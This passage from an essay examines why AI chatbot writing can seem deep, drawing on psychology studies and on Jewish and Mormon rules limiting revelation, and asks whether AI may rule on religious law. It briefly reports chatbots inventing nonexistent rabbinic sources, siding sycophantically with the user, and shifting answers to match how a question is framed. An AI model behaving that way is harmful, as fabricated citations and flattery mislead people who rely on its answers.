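Edwards relied on his observation of revivals, but psychologists have since tested a similar point using sentences with no intended meaning. In 2015 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked people to rate the profundity of statements from two websites that randomly combine impressive words into grammatical sentences. *Culture as a Moderator of Epistemically Suspect Beliefs*, a later study that used the same materials, gives the example "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". Its participants rated ten such sentences, ten motivational quotations and ten mundane statements from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound).

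In another study with these sentences, *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound*, participants rated the random ones 2.66 on average, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. They rated a set of meaningful sentences 3.16, only half a point higher. If the scores followed a bell curve, their spread and correlation imply that roughly a quarter of the participants rated the random sentences higher on average than the meaningful ones.

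The half-point gap depends on which sentences the researchers used for comparison. *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound* calls its meaningful sentences "mundane", but its example is "A wet person does not fear the rain". The other study lists almost the same sentence as a motivational quotation, and its mundane example is about newborn babies needing constant attention. The gap may therefore be between nonsense and proverbs, which would make the meaningful sentences' higher scores less surprising.

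The ratings also partly measure how generously a person rates. In *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound*, people who gave high scores to the random sentences tended to give high scores to the others too, with a correlation of 0.52. A Swedish study, *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior*, dealt with this by subtracting each person's average rating for seven meaningless sentences from their average for seven genuinely profound ones. The two averages were only weakly correlated, at 0.21. Participants were not especially gullible, and they gave a Swedish version of the sentence about hidden meaning and abstract beauty 2.62 out of 6 for being meaningful and worth considering. Because people differ in how well they separate the two kinds of sentence, a sense of depth is better evidence from some readers than from others.

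Craig Dalton raised a more basic objection in 2016, that a reader may find real insight in a sentence that a machine assembled at random. Pennycook's group replied that they had defined such sentences by how they are produced, not by what a reader makes of them. Both can be right, since the insight would be the reader's own.

Participants in these experiments read single lines from crude generators, with no author to admire. A language model can sound deep for pages, and much of what it writes is also true. The ratings show that words can seem fairly deep with no thought behind them, but they do not measure how often this happens with a chatbot.

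### The guru effect

Dan Sperber, a French cognitive scientist, explained in his 2010 essay *The Guru Effect* why readers work harder to find meaning in an admired author's writing. Readers normally give up on obscure writing and think less of the writer. But when they already trust the author, they assume that the difficulty is their own fault and that the effort will be worthwhile. They look for an interpretation and usually find one, because an obscure passage allows many. They cannot confirm that it is what the author meant, so they suspect the passage means something more. They then credit the author with ideas they worked out themselves, and trust the author even more the next time.

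Other followers strengthen the effect. Each sees the others taking the text seriously and treats that as a sign that it is meaningful. But the others may be reasoning the same way, so the effect can grow even if nobody in the group has understood the text.

Sperber offered an argument rather than an experiment. The habit he described is often sensible. A physics student who persists with a baffling textbook because a teacher recommended it will probably be glad of it. But the student can eventually work the problems and check the answers, while a guru's followers may never be able to check what they were taught.

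A chatbot can gain this kind of trust by helping with ordinary tasks. Someone whose chatbot has fixed their spreadsheet and explained their lease has good reason to trust its answers. If it then writes something cryptic about their destiny, they may trust that too, although the earlier help is no evidence that it is right about destinies. The chatbot will also explain any obscure line in as many ways as the user likes, whereas a human guru's followers have to work out explanations themselves, and some lose patience.

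### Why AI prose can seem deep

Recent studies of AI writing describe one quality that makes it easy to enjoy and another that makes it hard to follow. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* that language models naturally produce kitsch. They use the philosopher Tomas Kulka's account, in which kitsch appeals to stock emotions, presents its subject in a conventional and instantly recognizable form, and adds little to what the audience already associates with it. Training models to produce likely continuations favours conventional wording, and tuning them on human ratings favours whatever most people like.

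To test this, the researchers took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o summarized the premise of each story and then, without seeing the original again, wrote a new story from the summary. They showed the pairs to 101 people without revealing who or what had written them. In 67% of the ratings, people enjoyed the AI story more.

Whether participants also found the AI story kitschier depended on which of four definitions of kitsch they chose. Those who defined it as emotionally charged content picked the AI story as kitschier 85.1% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who defined it as writing that is easy to absorb and 31.8% for those who defined it as bad art. The researchers put most weight on the first two definitions because scholars use similar ones, but nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two. The preference for the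 AI stories is the firmer result because it held in all four groups.

People have shown similar preferences with more serious material. Klinge and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred ChatGPT's poems to those of human poets, and rated its answers to medical questions above physicians' answers for both quality and empathy. The closest comparison to spiritual counsel is probably *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025), a study in which Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The chatbot's advice may have been better, but the ratings can't establish that, because they measure how thoughtful the advice seemed.

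The way the same words appear on a screen can change that impression. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, showed 297 people AI-written text that appeared in different ways. People rated its quality highest when it appeared at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than most people read. They rated it lower at 6,000 words a minute, and found the tool less trustworthy when the letters appeared backwards or in random order.

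Newer models' writing can be harder to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models. They counted features that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty, such as stacks of nouns, missing optional words, and inanimate subjects doing what normally only living things do. All nine of the most advanced models used more unusual word sequences and more of these inanimate subjects than human writers did.

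To separate style from content, the researchers machine-translated the text into Japanese and back, which changed the wording but kept roughly the same meaning. Most of the difficult features became rarer, so the models could have expressed much the same content more plainly.

Clark and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards correct answers in mathematics and coding but not clarity, together with pressure to be brief. They tested this by rewarding a small model for turning records of events into correct English sentences and penalizing it for length. The model soon began dropping the optional word "that", even in phrases it had not practised. When they left out the part of training that normally keeps a model close to its original style, it dropped the word in more than 98% of cases. The habit spread much less to unrelated constructions, and an experiment on one small model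 cannot establish why commercial models write as they do. The problem may also be easing, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

The study did not measure whether people found the text profound. But one of its examples of an inanimate subject, "The whole conversation is eating its own tail", sounds slightly oracular, like the sentence about hidden meaning transforming abstract beauty. In both, something abstract performs a vivid action, and the reader has to work out what that could mean. Sperber's account predicts that readers who trust the source will assume the effort is worthwhile. So AI prose might seem deep because it is pleasantly easy to read, as in the stories, or because it is hard, and neither quality depends on whether the claim is true.

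### The Xeno Sutra

A text might be worth reading closely even if nobody meant anything by it. *The Xeno Sutra* (Shanahan, Das and Thurman, 2025) argues this about a Buddhist-style scripture written by ChatGPT. Murray Shanahan is a computer scientist who works part-time for Google, and Robert Thurman is a well-known scholar of Buddhism. After a long conversation about consciousness, Shanahan asked the o3 model for a message from Maitreya, the future Buddha, so strange that "no human alive today can grasp its full meaning". The model wrote four versions, and Shanahan and his co-authors kept the one with the most striking imagery and apparent depth.

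The result has twelve verses, full of paradoxes such as a mirror that remembers a face it has never seen. The authors searched the internet for 27 of its more unusual phrases and found no match for 21, so it was not simply copied. They read it as a poem about emptiness, the Buddhist teaching that nothing exists independently of everything else, and its four-syllable mantra as a story of division, reflection, sudden insight and silence.

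They argue that readers can cope with an endless supply of such texts by choosing a few and writing careful commentaries on them. The deeper the commentary a text prompts, the more meaning and value it gains. This has some basis in Buddhist tradition. Many sutras clearly date from after the Buddha's lifetime, and Tibetan Buddhists accept "revealed treasures", teachings that special individuals discovered long afterwards. Zen teachers also use riddles to loosen a student's habits of thought, which a riddle can do no matter who composed it. They claim only that readers can find meaning in the text, and do not say whether it comes from the model, the person who prompted it, the training text or the commentators.

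This is a good argument that such a text can have value for a reader. A useful train of thought is no less useful because a chatbot's line started it. But the depth of a commentary may depend mostly on the commentator, so it may not show which texts are good. A scholar like Thurman could probably have written something interesting about the three rejected versions too. A fairer test would give commentators several texts, some assembled at random, without telling them which were which.

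The argument gives much less reason to think a claim is true. The authors find "accurate descriptions, in coded form" of how engineers train and run language models. For instance, they interpret a library in which every book is "the first half of your autobiography" as suggesting the training text. Readers who already know how training works can recognize it in that line, but nobody could learn how training works from it. The mathematics that Allan Brooks developed with ChatGPT was supposed to break encryption, and even the richest commentary on it would not have changed whether it could.

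Shanahan and colleagues compare this use of AI to a potent, mind-altering drug. They warn that if a user wants to believe that a godlike being has chosen them, the model may convince them that one has. They recommend regular "reality checks" with family, friends or human teachers.

The distinction is harder to keep in practice, because a text that someone values can easily come to include claims. A grieving person may take comfort in a letter written in the voice of a dead parent while knowing that a chatbot wrote it. If the letter then says that the parent is really speaking, or that the parent wants the house sold, the comfort is not evidence for either statement.

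### How much a sense of depth should change a judgement

A sense of depth can still be weak evidence for a claim. To illustrate how weak, suppose that chatbots produce 1,000 striking claims, of which 20 are sound, and that a sense of depth accompanies 80% of the sound claims and 60% of the unsound ones. These figures are made up, because the true ones are unknown. The feeling would then accompany 16 sound claims and 588 unsound ones, so it would raise the chance that a claim is sound from 2% to about 2.6%.

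| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems deep | 16 | 588 | 604 |
| Does not seem deep | 4 | 392 | 396 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Before considering how a claim feels, a user should give it a 2% chance of being sound. If it seems deep, the chance rises to 16 in 604, or about 2.6%, so the claim is still almost certainly unsound. Most of the sound claims seem deep, which may be what people remember, but the 588 unsound claims that also seem deep far outnumber them.

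A sign's likelihood ratio measures how much more often it appears when a claim is sound than when it is unsound. Here the ratio is 80% divided by 60%, or 1.33. Multiplying the initial odds that the claim is sound by this ratio gives the updated odds, so 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, becomes 1.33 to 49. Edwards's "no sign one way or the other" corresponds to a ratio of exactly 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. A much more informative sign, with a ratio of 9, would raise the chance that the claim is sound from 2% to about 16%, and a ratio of 49 would raise it to 50%.

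Several weak signs can add up, but only if they are independent, meaning that their errors have different causes. It would take 14 independent signs with a ratio of 1.33 to make this claim more likely than not. Feeling moved again when rereading the text the next day would not count as a second sign, because the same prose would cause both reactions. A friend's reaction to the same paragraph would be only a little more independent.

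A sense of depth is even weaker evidence when the user can keep trying. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for four versions of an idea, the same number as the Xeno Sutra had, and keeps the most impressive one. If each version independently has the same chance of seeming deep as in the table, at least one will seem deep for 99.8% of sound ideas and 97.4% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.02, and the chance that the idea is sound stays at about 2%.

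## Limiting in advance what a revelation may decide

People judge a striking message badly while they are still excited about it. The rabbis avoided part of this problem by agreeing in advance which questions no revelation could decide. When someone claimed heavenly support on one of those questions, nobody had to work out whether the support was real, because it could not change the ruling.

### The Oven of Akhnai

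The best-known source for this rule is a story in the Babylonian Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and debate that took shape around the sixth century CE. In the story, someone had cut a clay oven crosswise into sections and put sand between them. As Bednarsh explains in *Lo Ba-Shamayim Hi*, Rabbi Eliezer held that the sand kept the oven from counting as a complete vessel, so it could not become ritually impure. The other sages held that it could, because it still worked as an oven.

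In Sefaria's translation of *Bava Metzia 59b*, Eliezer gives every argument he can think of, and his colleagues accept none of them. He then says that if the law agrees with him, a carob tree will prove it, and the tree leaps a hundred cubits, roughly 50 metres. The sages reply that nobody cites a carob tree as legal proof. He makes a stream run backwards and gets the same reply. He calls on the walls of the study hall, which begin to topple, but Rabbi Joshua scolds them for meddling in an argument between scholars. They stop falling out of respect for Joshua but stay leaning out of respect for Eliezer.

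Finally Eliezer appeals to heaven. A heavenly voice (*bat kol*) asks the sages why they are arguing with him, since the law is always as he says. Joshua stands up and quotes Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." Rabbi Jeremiah later explained that God gave the Torah at Sinai and wrote in it that people should follow the majority, so they pay no attention to a heavenly voice. Years afterwards another rabbi met the prophet Elijah and asked how God had reacted. Elijah replied that God had smiled and said, "My children have triumphed over Me."

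The two verses did not originally mean quite this. Gross (2021), in *Does God Have Halakhic Authority?*, points out that Moses was encouraging the Israelites by telling them that the commandment was within their reach, so nobody needed to go up to heaven to fetch it. The rabbis turned this into a rule that gave them authority. They had to reinterpret the majority verse even more, since it begins by warning people not to follow a crowd into doing wrong. But the sages still relied on revelation, using what God had said at Sinai, which both sides already accepted, to rule out a new message on the same subject.

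The Talmud's story continues after God's smile, where retellings often stop. That same day the sages burned everything Eliezer had declared pure and voted to ostracize him. His student Akiva went to tell him, dressed in black, and sat at the distance required from an outcast. Eliezer wept, and blight struck a third of the world's olives, wheat and barley. A wave nearly drowned Rabban Gamliel, the head of the court, who pleaded that he had acted only to stop disputes from multiplying. The sea calmed, but Eliezer's wife, Gamliel's sister, no longer dared to let her husband say the daily prayer of supplication. One day she failed to stop him, and her brother died.

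The story belongs to a discussion of hurting people with words. The sages could have outvoted Eliezer without hurting him. The Talmud scholar Jeffrey Rubenstein, quoted in My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59*, concludes that God accepts majority rule, but not as an excuse for causing pain.

### Why the majority should win

Medieval rabbis still had to explain why anyone should rule against God's stated opinion. Nissim ben Jacob, an eleventh-century Tunisian scholar, doubted that the voice had given God's opinion on this case. When it said that the law agreed with Eliezer everywhere, it might have meant everywhere except here. Or God might have been testing the sages, as Deuteronomy warns that he may test people by letting a false prophet work wonders. Bednarsh finds both ideas hard to reconcile with the ending, in which God seems to admit that he has lost.

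Nissim of Gerona, a fourteenth-century Spanish rabbi known as the Ran, accepted that the sages might have been wrong about the oven. He thought the rule was worth the error because the alternative was to let the law depend on wonders. Some generations have no prophets, but every generation has people who can reason. Other people can also examine and rebut an argument, whereas a charlatan can fake a wonder well enough to fool even great scholars.

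The Ran then raised an objection to his own view. He believed that keeping the commandments benefits the soul and breaking them harms it. A poison kills whoever drinks it even if every doctor agrees that it is harmless, so a vote should not make a forbidden act safe either. He answered that perhaps people occasionally suffer such harm, but the benefits of the system outweigh it. Or perhaps the good of obeying the sages cancels out the harm of the particular mistake.

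Aryeh Leib Heller, who wrote in Galicia around 1800, went further. He argued that God preferred the truth that people reach by their own reasoning, however imperfect, and that a proper ruling can make a harmful act harmless. That is easier to accept where a ruling determines the fact, as an umpire's call determines whether a batter is out, than where it can't, as with whether a drink is poisonous.

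### What Maimonides let a prophet do

Moses Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher, turned the principle into a detailed rule in his code of Jewish law (*Foundations of the Torah*, chapter 9). A prophet may not add a commandment, remove one or claim that God has revealed a new meaning for one. He also may not settle a legal dispute by announcing that God has told him which side is right. Anyone who does any of these things is a false prophet, and the penalty is death.

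A prophet who decides a question of law by prophecy contradicts the Torah even if the ruling is correct, according to a commentary cited in the notes to *Yesodei haTorah Chapter 9*, an annotated edition, because the Torah tells people to decide the law by reasoning. Maimonides wrote that if a thousand prophets as great as Elijah took one side of a legal question and a thousand and one sages took the other, the law would follow the sages. Prophets could take part in legal debates, but only as scholars.

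Maimonides allowed prophets to urge people to keep the commandments and to tell them when to go to war or how to build a city wall. Prophets could also order people to break any commandment temporarily, except the ban on idolatry. Elijah did so when he offered a sacrifice on Mount Carmel to discredit the prophets of Baal, although the law allowed sacrifices only at the Temple. If anyone had asked whether the law had changed, Elijah would have said that the exception was for that day alone.

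These orders were binding. Maimonides imagined a prophet who tells everyone to take up arms on the Sabbath, and a pious old man who stays at home because he has never broken it. He wrote that the old man deserves death at God's hands. A court could also suspend a law temporarily, but only if most of its judges agreed, whereas a prophet needed nobody's agreement.

The rule stopped a prophet from permanently changing the law, but it did much less to prevent a single disastrous command. A day of needless war could do far more damage than a wrong ruling about an oven. Maimonides addressed that danger separately by requiring people to test a prophet's predictions before obeying him.

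### Heavenly voices that rabbis accepted

Other rabbis did let heaven influence the law. In the first century, the followers of two teachers, Hillel and Shammai, disagreed about hundreds of questions. A heavenly voice declared that both schools spoke "the words of the living God" but that the law followed Hillel's. Gross shows that the Jerusalem Talmud, which is older than the Babylonian one, treats the voice's ruling as binding and declares that anyone who violates the rulings of Hillel's school deserves death. One passage in the Babylonian Talmud attributes the principle of ignoring heavenly voices to Rabbi Joshua alone.

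The Jewish sect that lived at Qumran, near the Dead Sea, before and during the first century took the opposite approach to Joshua's. Its members believed that God kept revealing hidden details of the law to their leaders. They also blamed other Jews for breaking these laws, saying that those Jews had never tried to learn them.

The Tosafists, medieval commentators who worked mainly in France and Germany, had to explain why the sages obeyed the voice that favoured Hillel's school and ignored the one that favoured Eliezer. They suggested two explanations:

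- Heavenly voices usually count, but Eliezer had demanded this one in the middle of an argument. Heaven may have backed him only to spare him embarrassment, trusting the sages to know better.
- A voice cannot overrule a clear majority, but it can break a deadlock. Hillel's school had more members and Shammai's had sharper ones. Each school won by its own standard, so the ordinary rules could not settle the matter.

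On Bednarsh's reading, Maimonides accepted neither explanation. He held that the law follows Hillel's school because most later sages found its reasoning better, not because of the voice.

Some medieval rabbis openly relied on heaven in deciding legal questions. Taragin's *Relying On A Bat Kol or Other Non-Rational Halakhic Sources* describes how Abraham ben David, a French critic of Maimonides, defended a ruling about a clipped myrtle branch by saying that the holy spirit had long been present in his study hall. Jacob of Marvège put legal questions to heaven and published the replies that came to him in dreams. Ovadia Yosef, a leading Israeli rabbi of the twentieth century, gave Jacob's book no legal weight. He argued that even the Tosafists had accepted only voices that many people heard, and that a dream may contain only the dreamer's own thoughts.

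Taragin also suggests a narrower reading of Maimonides. If Maimonides objected to prophecy because it gives a verdict without reasons, he might have accepted a good argument from a heavenly source, since scholars could judge the argument for themselves. On this reading, the source doesn't affect the argument's weight.

In the sixteenth century Joseph Karo wrote the *Shulchan Aruch*, which is still the standard code of Jewish law. For decades he also kept a diary of visits from a heavenly mentor that spoke through his own mouth and identified itself as the Mishnah, the earliest rabbinic law code. His friends heard it at least once. The mentor gave him mystical teachings, scolded him for eating and sleeping too much, and promised that he would die a martyr by fire, but he did not die that way.

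Karo kept this voice largely out of his public rulings, which he argued from books that other people could also read. According to Abraham Gombiner, a seventeenth-century commentator, the mentor warned Karo not to have meat or wine on the Jewish New Year. Karo could follow that warning himself, but his code tells people to eat, drink and rejoice on that day. He also wrote the commentary, cited above, on how even a correct ruling can mark a false prophet.

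Christine Hayes, a scholar of rabbinic law, doubts that the oven story reflects a confident community. Sefaria's *The Oven of Akhnai and the Anxiety of Rabbinic Authority* summarizes her 2006 article. Early rabbis in the Land of Israel, who lived under Roman law and saw jurists override ordinary rules, used their own powers boldly. Under one third-century ruling, if a woman remarried after two witnesses testified that her husband was dead and he then came back, the court was to tell him, "you are not he". Later rabbis in Babylonia increasingly avoided such rulings and tried to explain the old ones away, yet their writings contain the grandest claims about rabbinic authority.

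If Hayes is right, the story may have reassured people who were uneasy about the power they had inherited. The rule could still be good, but the story is poor evidence that rabbis often used it against heaven.

### Sabbatai Zevi

In 1665 Nathan of Gaza, a young mystic, announced that Sabbatai Zevi was the messiah. Sabbatai, from Smyrna in the Ottoman Empire, had been breaking religious law in public for years. After the announcement he cancelled fast days, including the one that mourns the destruction of the Temple, and on one Sabbath he broke into a synagogue with an axe. Nathan told people to believe in him without asking for signs.

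Maimonides's rule should have settled the matter, since Sabbatai was abolishing laws rather than suspending them for a day. Jacob Sasportas, a rabbi living in Hamburg, said so at the time and quoted Maimonides in his letters. The rabbis of Jerusalem expelled Sabbatai. But in Smyrna his followers drove out the chief rabbi, who opposed him, and another rabbi who had opposed him joined them and took the post. People from Yemen to Amsterdam sold their belongings and prepared to leave for the Holy Land.

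The believers also answered the rule by citing the prophet Zechariah, who had promised that the fasts would one day become feasts. If the messiah had come, they argued, cancelling the fasts fulfilled the law. The question then was whether he had come, which no legal rule could settle. Majority rule did not help either, because in many towns the majority believed.

In September 1666 the sultan's court gave Sabbatai a choice between death and conversion to Islam, and he converted. Most followers stopped believing in him, but Nathan explained the conversion as a secret part of the messiah's mission, and some kept their faith. The limit had been in writing for almost five hundred years, and it failed because too few people with authority were willing to apply it.

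### Hiram Page's stone

The young Mormon church in New York State tried a different limit in 1830. Hiram Page, an early follower of the church's founder, Joseph Smith, received revelations through a stone about how to organize the church and where to build its holy city. Several prominent members believed him, including Oliver Cowdery, Smith's closest associate. They could hardly object to his using a stone, since Smith had used one himself when he dictated the Book of Mormon.

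In September Smith announced a revelation addressed to Cowdery, now section 28 of the Latter-day Saint scripture *Doctrine and Covenants*. Under its terms, only Smith could receive commandments for the whole church. Cowdery could teach with inspiration but could not issue commands. Cowdery was to tell Page privately that the messages were not from God and that Satan had deceived him. At a conference later that month, Page and the other members renounced the stone.

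The rabbis had limited which questions a revelation could settle, whereas Smith limited who could receive one for the whole church. Members could still seek guidance for their own lives, much as Catholics may value a private revelation although it binds nobody. Smith's rule was easy to apply, because nobody needed to examine the stone or the messages. But it came after the dispute had begun, as a revelation to the man whose authority it protected, so a member who doubted Smith would have had no independent reason to accept it. The rule also established only that Page had no authority to instruct the church, while Cowdery had to tell him that Satan had deceived him, which was a further claim.

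The Latter-day Saints' handbook has also covered AI since December 2025. It states that AI cannot replace "the gift of divine inspiration" or the effort needed to receive it, according to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Members may use AI for research, editing and translation, but not as a substitute for the spiritual work of preparing talks, lessons, prayers or blessings. Local leaders should not rely on it when people ask them for medical, financial or legal advice. A few months before the rule appeared, Gerrit Gong, one of the church's apostles, said that AI cannot "generate truth from God".

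Page was a rival source of commandments, but the handbook is mainly about using AI as a shortcut. David Bednar, another apostle, had warned students in 2024 not to let fast and supposedly accurate technology tempt them to skip the work that brings blessings. On this view, even an error-free talk written by a chatbot would be unacceptable if the speaker had let it replace that work, so the objection does not weaken as models improve.

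A church with central leadership can give such guidance to 32,000 congregations at once. At a meeting on AI ethics in Athens in May 2026, leaders from less centralized religions admired the handbook but doubted they could copy it. "No centralization like that can be expected in Israel or Judaism," said Dodie Katz, who works for a Jewish educational institution, according to the Deseret News.

### Whether an AI may rule on Jewish law

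Rabbis have instead debated the question among themselves, and most of those who wrote or spoke about it in 2025 and 2026 opposed letting an AI issue rulings. They gave different reasons, some of which would no longer apply if the models became accurate enough.

*ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026) reports a lesson by Aharon Harel, head of an Israeli yeshiva, a school for Talmud study. Harel discussed two articles in *Techumin*, a journal of Jewish law. One rejects the idea of an AI authority and the other considers what future systems might do, but both conclude that nobody should rely on today's systems for rulings. Harel agreed. AI had referred him to rabbinic rulings that did not exist, in books with believable titles, and had made something up in response to nearly every complex question he asked. He still uses it almost every day, "because it gets half the things right".

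A recent test, HalachaBench, had more encouraging results. It gave several models real exams from Israel's Chief Rabbinate, without internet access and with questions published after the models' training. According to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report *Авторы проекта HalachaBench рассказали о том, как ИИ проходил экзамен на раввина* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scored almost 80 out of 100 and Grok about 22. The models did well on prayer and tithes, where the rules are more formal, and worst on marital intimacy and family purity. Other AI models marked the exams, and the engineers compared their marks to reduce bias. An older OpenAI model beat a newer one because it gave fuller answers, so the scores partly reflect how much a model writes.

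These results are compatible with Harel's complaint, since a model may pass an exam and still invent a source when asked about an unusual case. But accuracy is improving, and Harel's deeper objection does not depend on it. He thinks a judge of Jewish law needs humility, reverence for heaven and a tradition received from teachers. "Even when AI no longer lies, it will not have reverence for Heaven," he said. He himself is afraid of misleading the people who ask him questions.

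David Bashevkin, who hosts the Jewish podcast 18Forty, thinks rabbis get their authority from the students and communities who choose to follow them, not from a diploma or from knowing the most. He concludes that an AI will never be such an authority. But if recognition creates authority, as Weber thought it did for charismatic leaders, a community could presumably recognize a machine. Bashevkin would need a further reason why it should not.

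Other writers look for that reason in the judge's position. *AI Paskening Halacha* (online by 2024) takes the Torah's instruction to go to the judges "in your days" to mean a living rabbi. Scribe Quarterly (2025) considers lineage, since a rabbi's standing depends partly on who taught him, and companies rarely reveal what texts they trained a chatbot on. In 2019 the Conservative movement, a more liberal branch of Judaism, approved Daniel Nevins's ruling *Artificial Intelligence*. Nevins allowed machines to help but argued that a human must remain responsible, above all in matters of life and death.

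Michael Abraham, an Israeli rabbi and philosopher, disagrees with most of this. In March 2025 a reader asked him whether "it is not in heaven" bars machines from ruling on religious law, since God gave the law to human beings and wants them to use their own judgement. In *Halakhic Ruling by AI*, Abraham replied that the machine imitates human judgement and rules as a person would have ruled. When the reader asked why anyone should set aside their own view for a machine's, Abraham asked who had told the reader to do that.

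His first reply makes good sense of the verse. A language model learned from what people wrote, including centuries of rabbinic argument, so it is no more a heavenly voice than a library is. Elsewhere Abraham argues that if a ruling is an attempt to find the correct answer, a good enough machine could in principle give one, though he makes an exception for formally binding authority. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a ruling is. A person seeking the right answer can reasonably consult whichever source is right most often, but accuracy alone does not provide a judge who takes responsibility.

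People who want the right answer from an AI may get different answers depending on how they ask, as a test from 2023 shows. Michael Broyde, a rabbi and law professor, gave ChatGPT a set of rabbinic texts and asked whether a man of priestly descent in a same-sex marriage may perform the priestly blessing, a question that hardly anyone had discussed. *AI and Jewish Law* reproduces the answers, which impressed Broyde, who had himself concluded that the law permits it. At first the model said that the man might technically be allowed to. When Broyde asked for a longer essay, it wrote that many authorities would probably consider him ineligible. When he asked for the strongest case for a ban, it argued for one. A scholar can learn from all three answers, but a person who wanted a ruling might have stopped at the first. Current models are much better, though a user can still ask again until a welcome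 answer appears.

Harel would let AI find sources if someone checks them in the books, but would not let it choose between authorities who disagree. On new questions, it can suggest where to start. He recently asked it about a case he could not find in Karo's code, followed its suggestion back to earlier rabbis, and consulted a colleague before deciding.

Zach Fish, who builds AI tools for Jewish texts, described on 18Forty a way to make the checking easier. A language model picks the most relevant passage, and ordinary software copies it from the original, so the model cannot misquote it. The model can still choose the wrong passage, and users may not want this kind of tool. Gil Student of the Orthodox Union, a large American Jewish organization, had hoped to build a chatbot that only quoted recorded lectures, but the feedback was that people wanted an answer.

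An opinion piece in J. Weekly describes a model that listed four ways to make an action permissible on the Sabbath, the last of which was to consult the local Orthodox rabbi. Someone in a hurry would probably stop at the first and miss the advice to consult a rabbi.

### Applying the limit to chatbots

People can limit what a revelation may decide without knowing where it came from. A rabbinical court that accepts no rulings from AI does not need to know whether a model is conscious, inspired or merely agreeable, and the same rule will apply to later models. A user can set the same kind of limit on a message that feels overwhelming without first explaining the feeling away. Michael Lines could have refused to act on ChatGPT's messages without deciding whether it was Jesus.

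But the sages' version mainly keeps out signs and voices, whereas a chatbot supplies arguments. Like Eliezer at the start of the story, it can answer every objection, and it can do so indefinitely. The Ran trusted reasoning because other people can find the mistakes in it. That works only if those people have the knowledge and the time, and a chatbot can produce plausible arguments much faster than anyone can check them. The sages also settled the matter by a vote among competent people, so Eliezer, who had only one vote, could not win simply by outlasting them.

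The Tosafists' suspicion of a voice demanded in the middle of an argument may be the most useful detail for judging AI. Most chatbot answers come on demand, often to a person who has a stake in the result. When a husband asks a chatbot whether he or his wife is right and it sides with him, his wife has good reason to give its answer very little weight. Chatbots' sycophancy makes the suspicion stronger than it was in Eliezer's case, where the Tosafists had to suppose that the heavenly voice sided with him out of tact.

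The limit also works only in a community with settled rules and somebody willing to enforce them. Most chatbot users have no court, and no tradition about what a persona may command. They can make their own rule, preferably while they are calm, that no conversation with a chatbot will decide, for example, whether they stop taking medication or empty a savings account. However, only the person who made the rule can enforce it, and the chatbot can help them argue for an exception. Maimonides allowed exceptions only for a limited time, and only when made by a prophet who had already passed a test or by a majority of a court's judges.

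The limit also cannot show whether a message is true. The sages could settle the status of the oven because the law gave them that power, but no vote could have settled whether Allan Brooks's mathematics broke encryption. The Ran's example of the poison applies directly to such claims. A community that refused to examine them would miss the real discoveries among them. It makes more sense to limit what people may do on a chatbot's word alone, and leave them free to investigate anything it suggests.

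## Checking predictions, signs and proofs

Limiting what a revelation may decide does not show whether it is true. The most direct way to find out is to check the message instead of the messenger, by waiting to see whether a prediction comes true or by testing a proof. The Hebrew Bible has a rule of this kind, and another that limits what people may conclude when a prediction succeeds.

### The two rules in Deuteronomy

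In Deuteronomy 18:21-22, Moses tells the Israelites how to recognize a message that God did not send. If a prophet makes a prediction in God's name and it does not come true, the message did not come from God.

In Deuteronomy 13:2-6, a prophet announces a sign, the sign comes true, and the prophet then urges people to worship other gods. They must refuse, because God is testing their loyalty. As *Prophecy and Legislation After Moses* (2020) points out, an accurate prediction therefore does not prove that a prophet is genuine, and even soothsayers are occasionally right.

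Without the rule in chapter 13, a prophet could gain unlimited obedience from one correct prediction, which might have been luck. Even a prophet who can reliably predict events may not know what people ought to do. For example, an astronomer's ability to predict an eclipse to the minute is not a reason for anyone to change religion.

But under this rule, a community judges a new message by what it already believes, so a community that was wrong about its covenant would reject a message that corrected it.

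### Maimonides's procedure

Maimonides, who barred prophets from settling points of law, also explained how to test one (*Foundations of the Torah*, chapter 10). According to OU Torah's *42. Testing a Prophet*, the candidate must already serve God in a way that befits a prophet, and must not try to add to the Torah or remove anything from it. People then ask for a prediction, rather than a miracle such as splitting the sea, and wait to see whether it comes true.

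Maimonides held that every detail of a prophet's prediction must come true, and that a single miss shows the prophet is false. He was this strict because diviners also get some things right. OU Torah's *43. Prophecies Always Come to Pass* explains that he borrowed an image from Jeremiah, comparing diviners' words to chaff with a little grain mixed in and God's word to pure grain. A Hebrew study guide to the chapter, *Foundations of the Torah*, gives repeated testing as the next step.

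Repetition makes a test stronger because a guesser is unlikely to keep being right. Someone who guesses the outcomes of ten events, each with even odds, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. But this assumes that people chose the prophet before the test began. If 1,000 people guess, there is about a 62% chance that at least one will guess all ten correctly, and the community may hear only about that person. A chatbot user can create the same illusion alone by asking for many predictions and remembering only the successes.

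Maimonides forbade people to keep testing a prophet out of doubt once the prophet had passed the required tests. Sefaria's *Sefer HaMitzvot, Negative Commandments 64* cites the verse in Deuteronomy against testing God as his source. The rule is reasonable if the prophet's knowledge comes from God. It would be a bad rule for chatbots, because companies change the model behind a familiar name, and a model that is excellent at one task may be poor at another.

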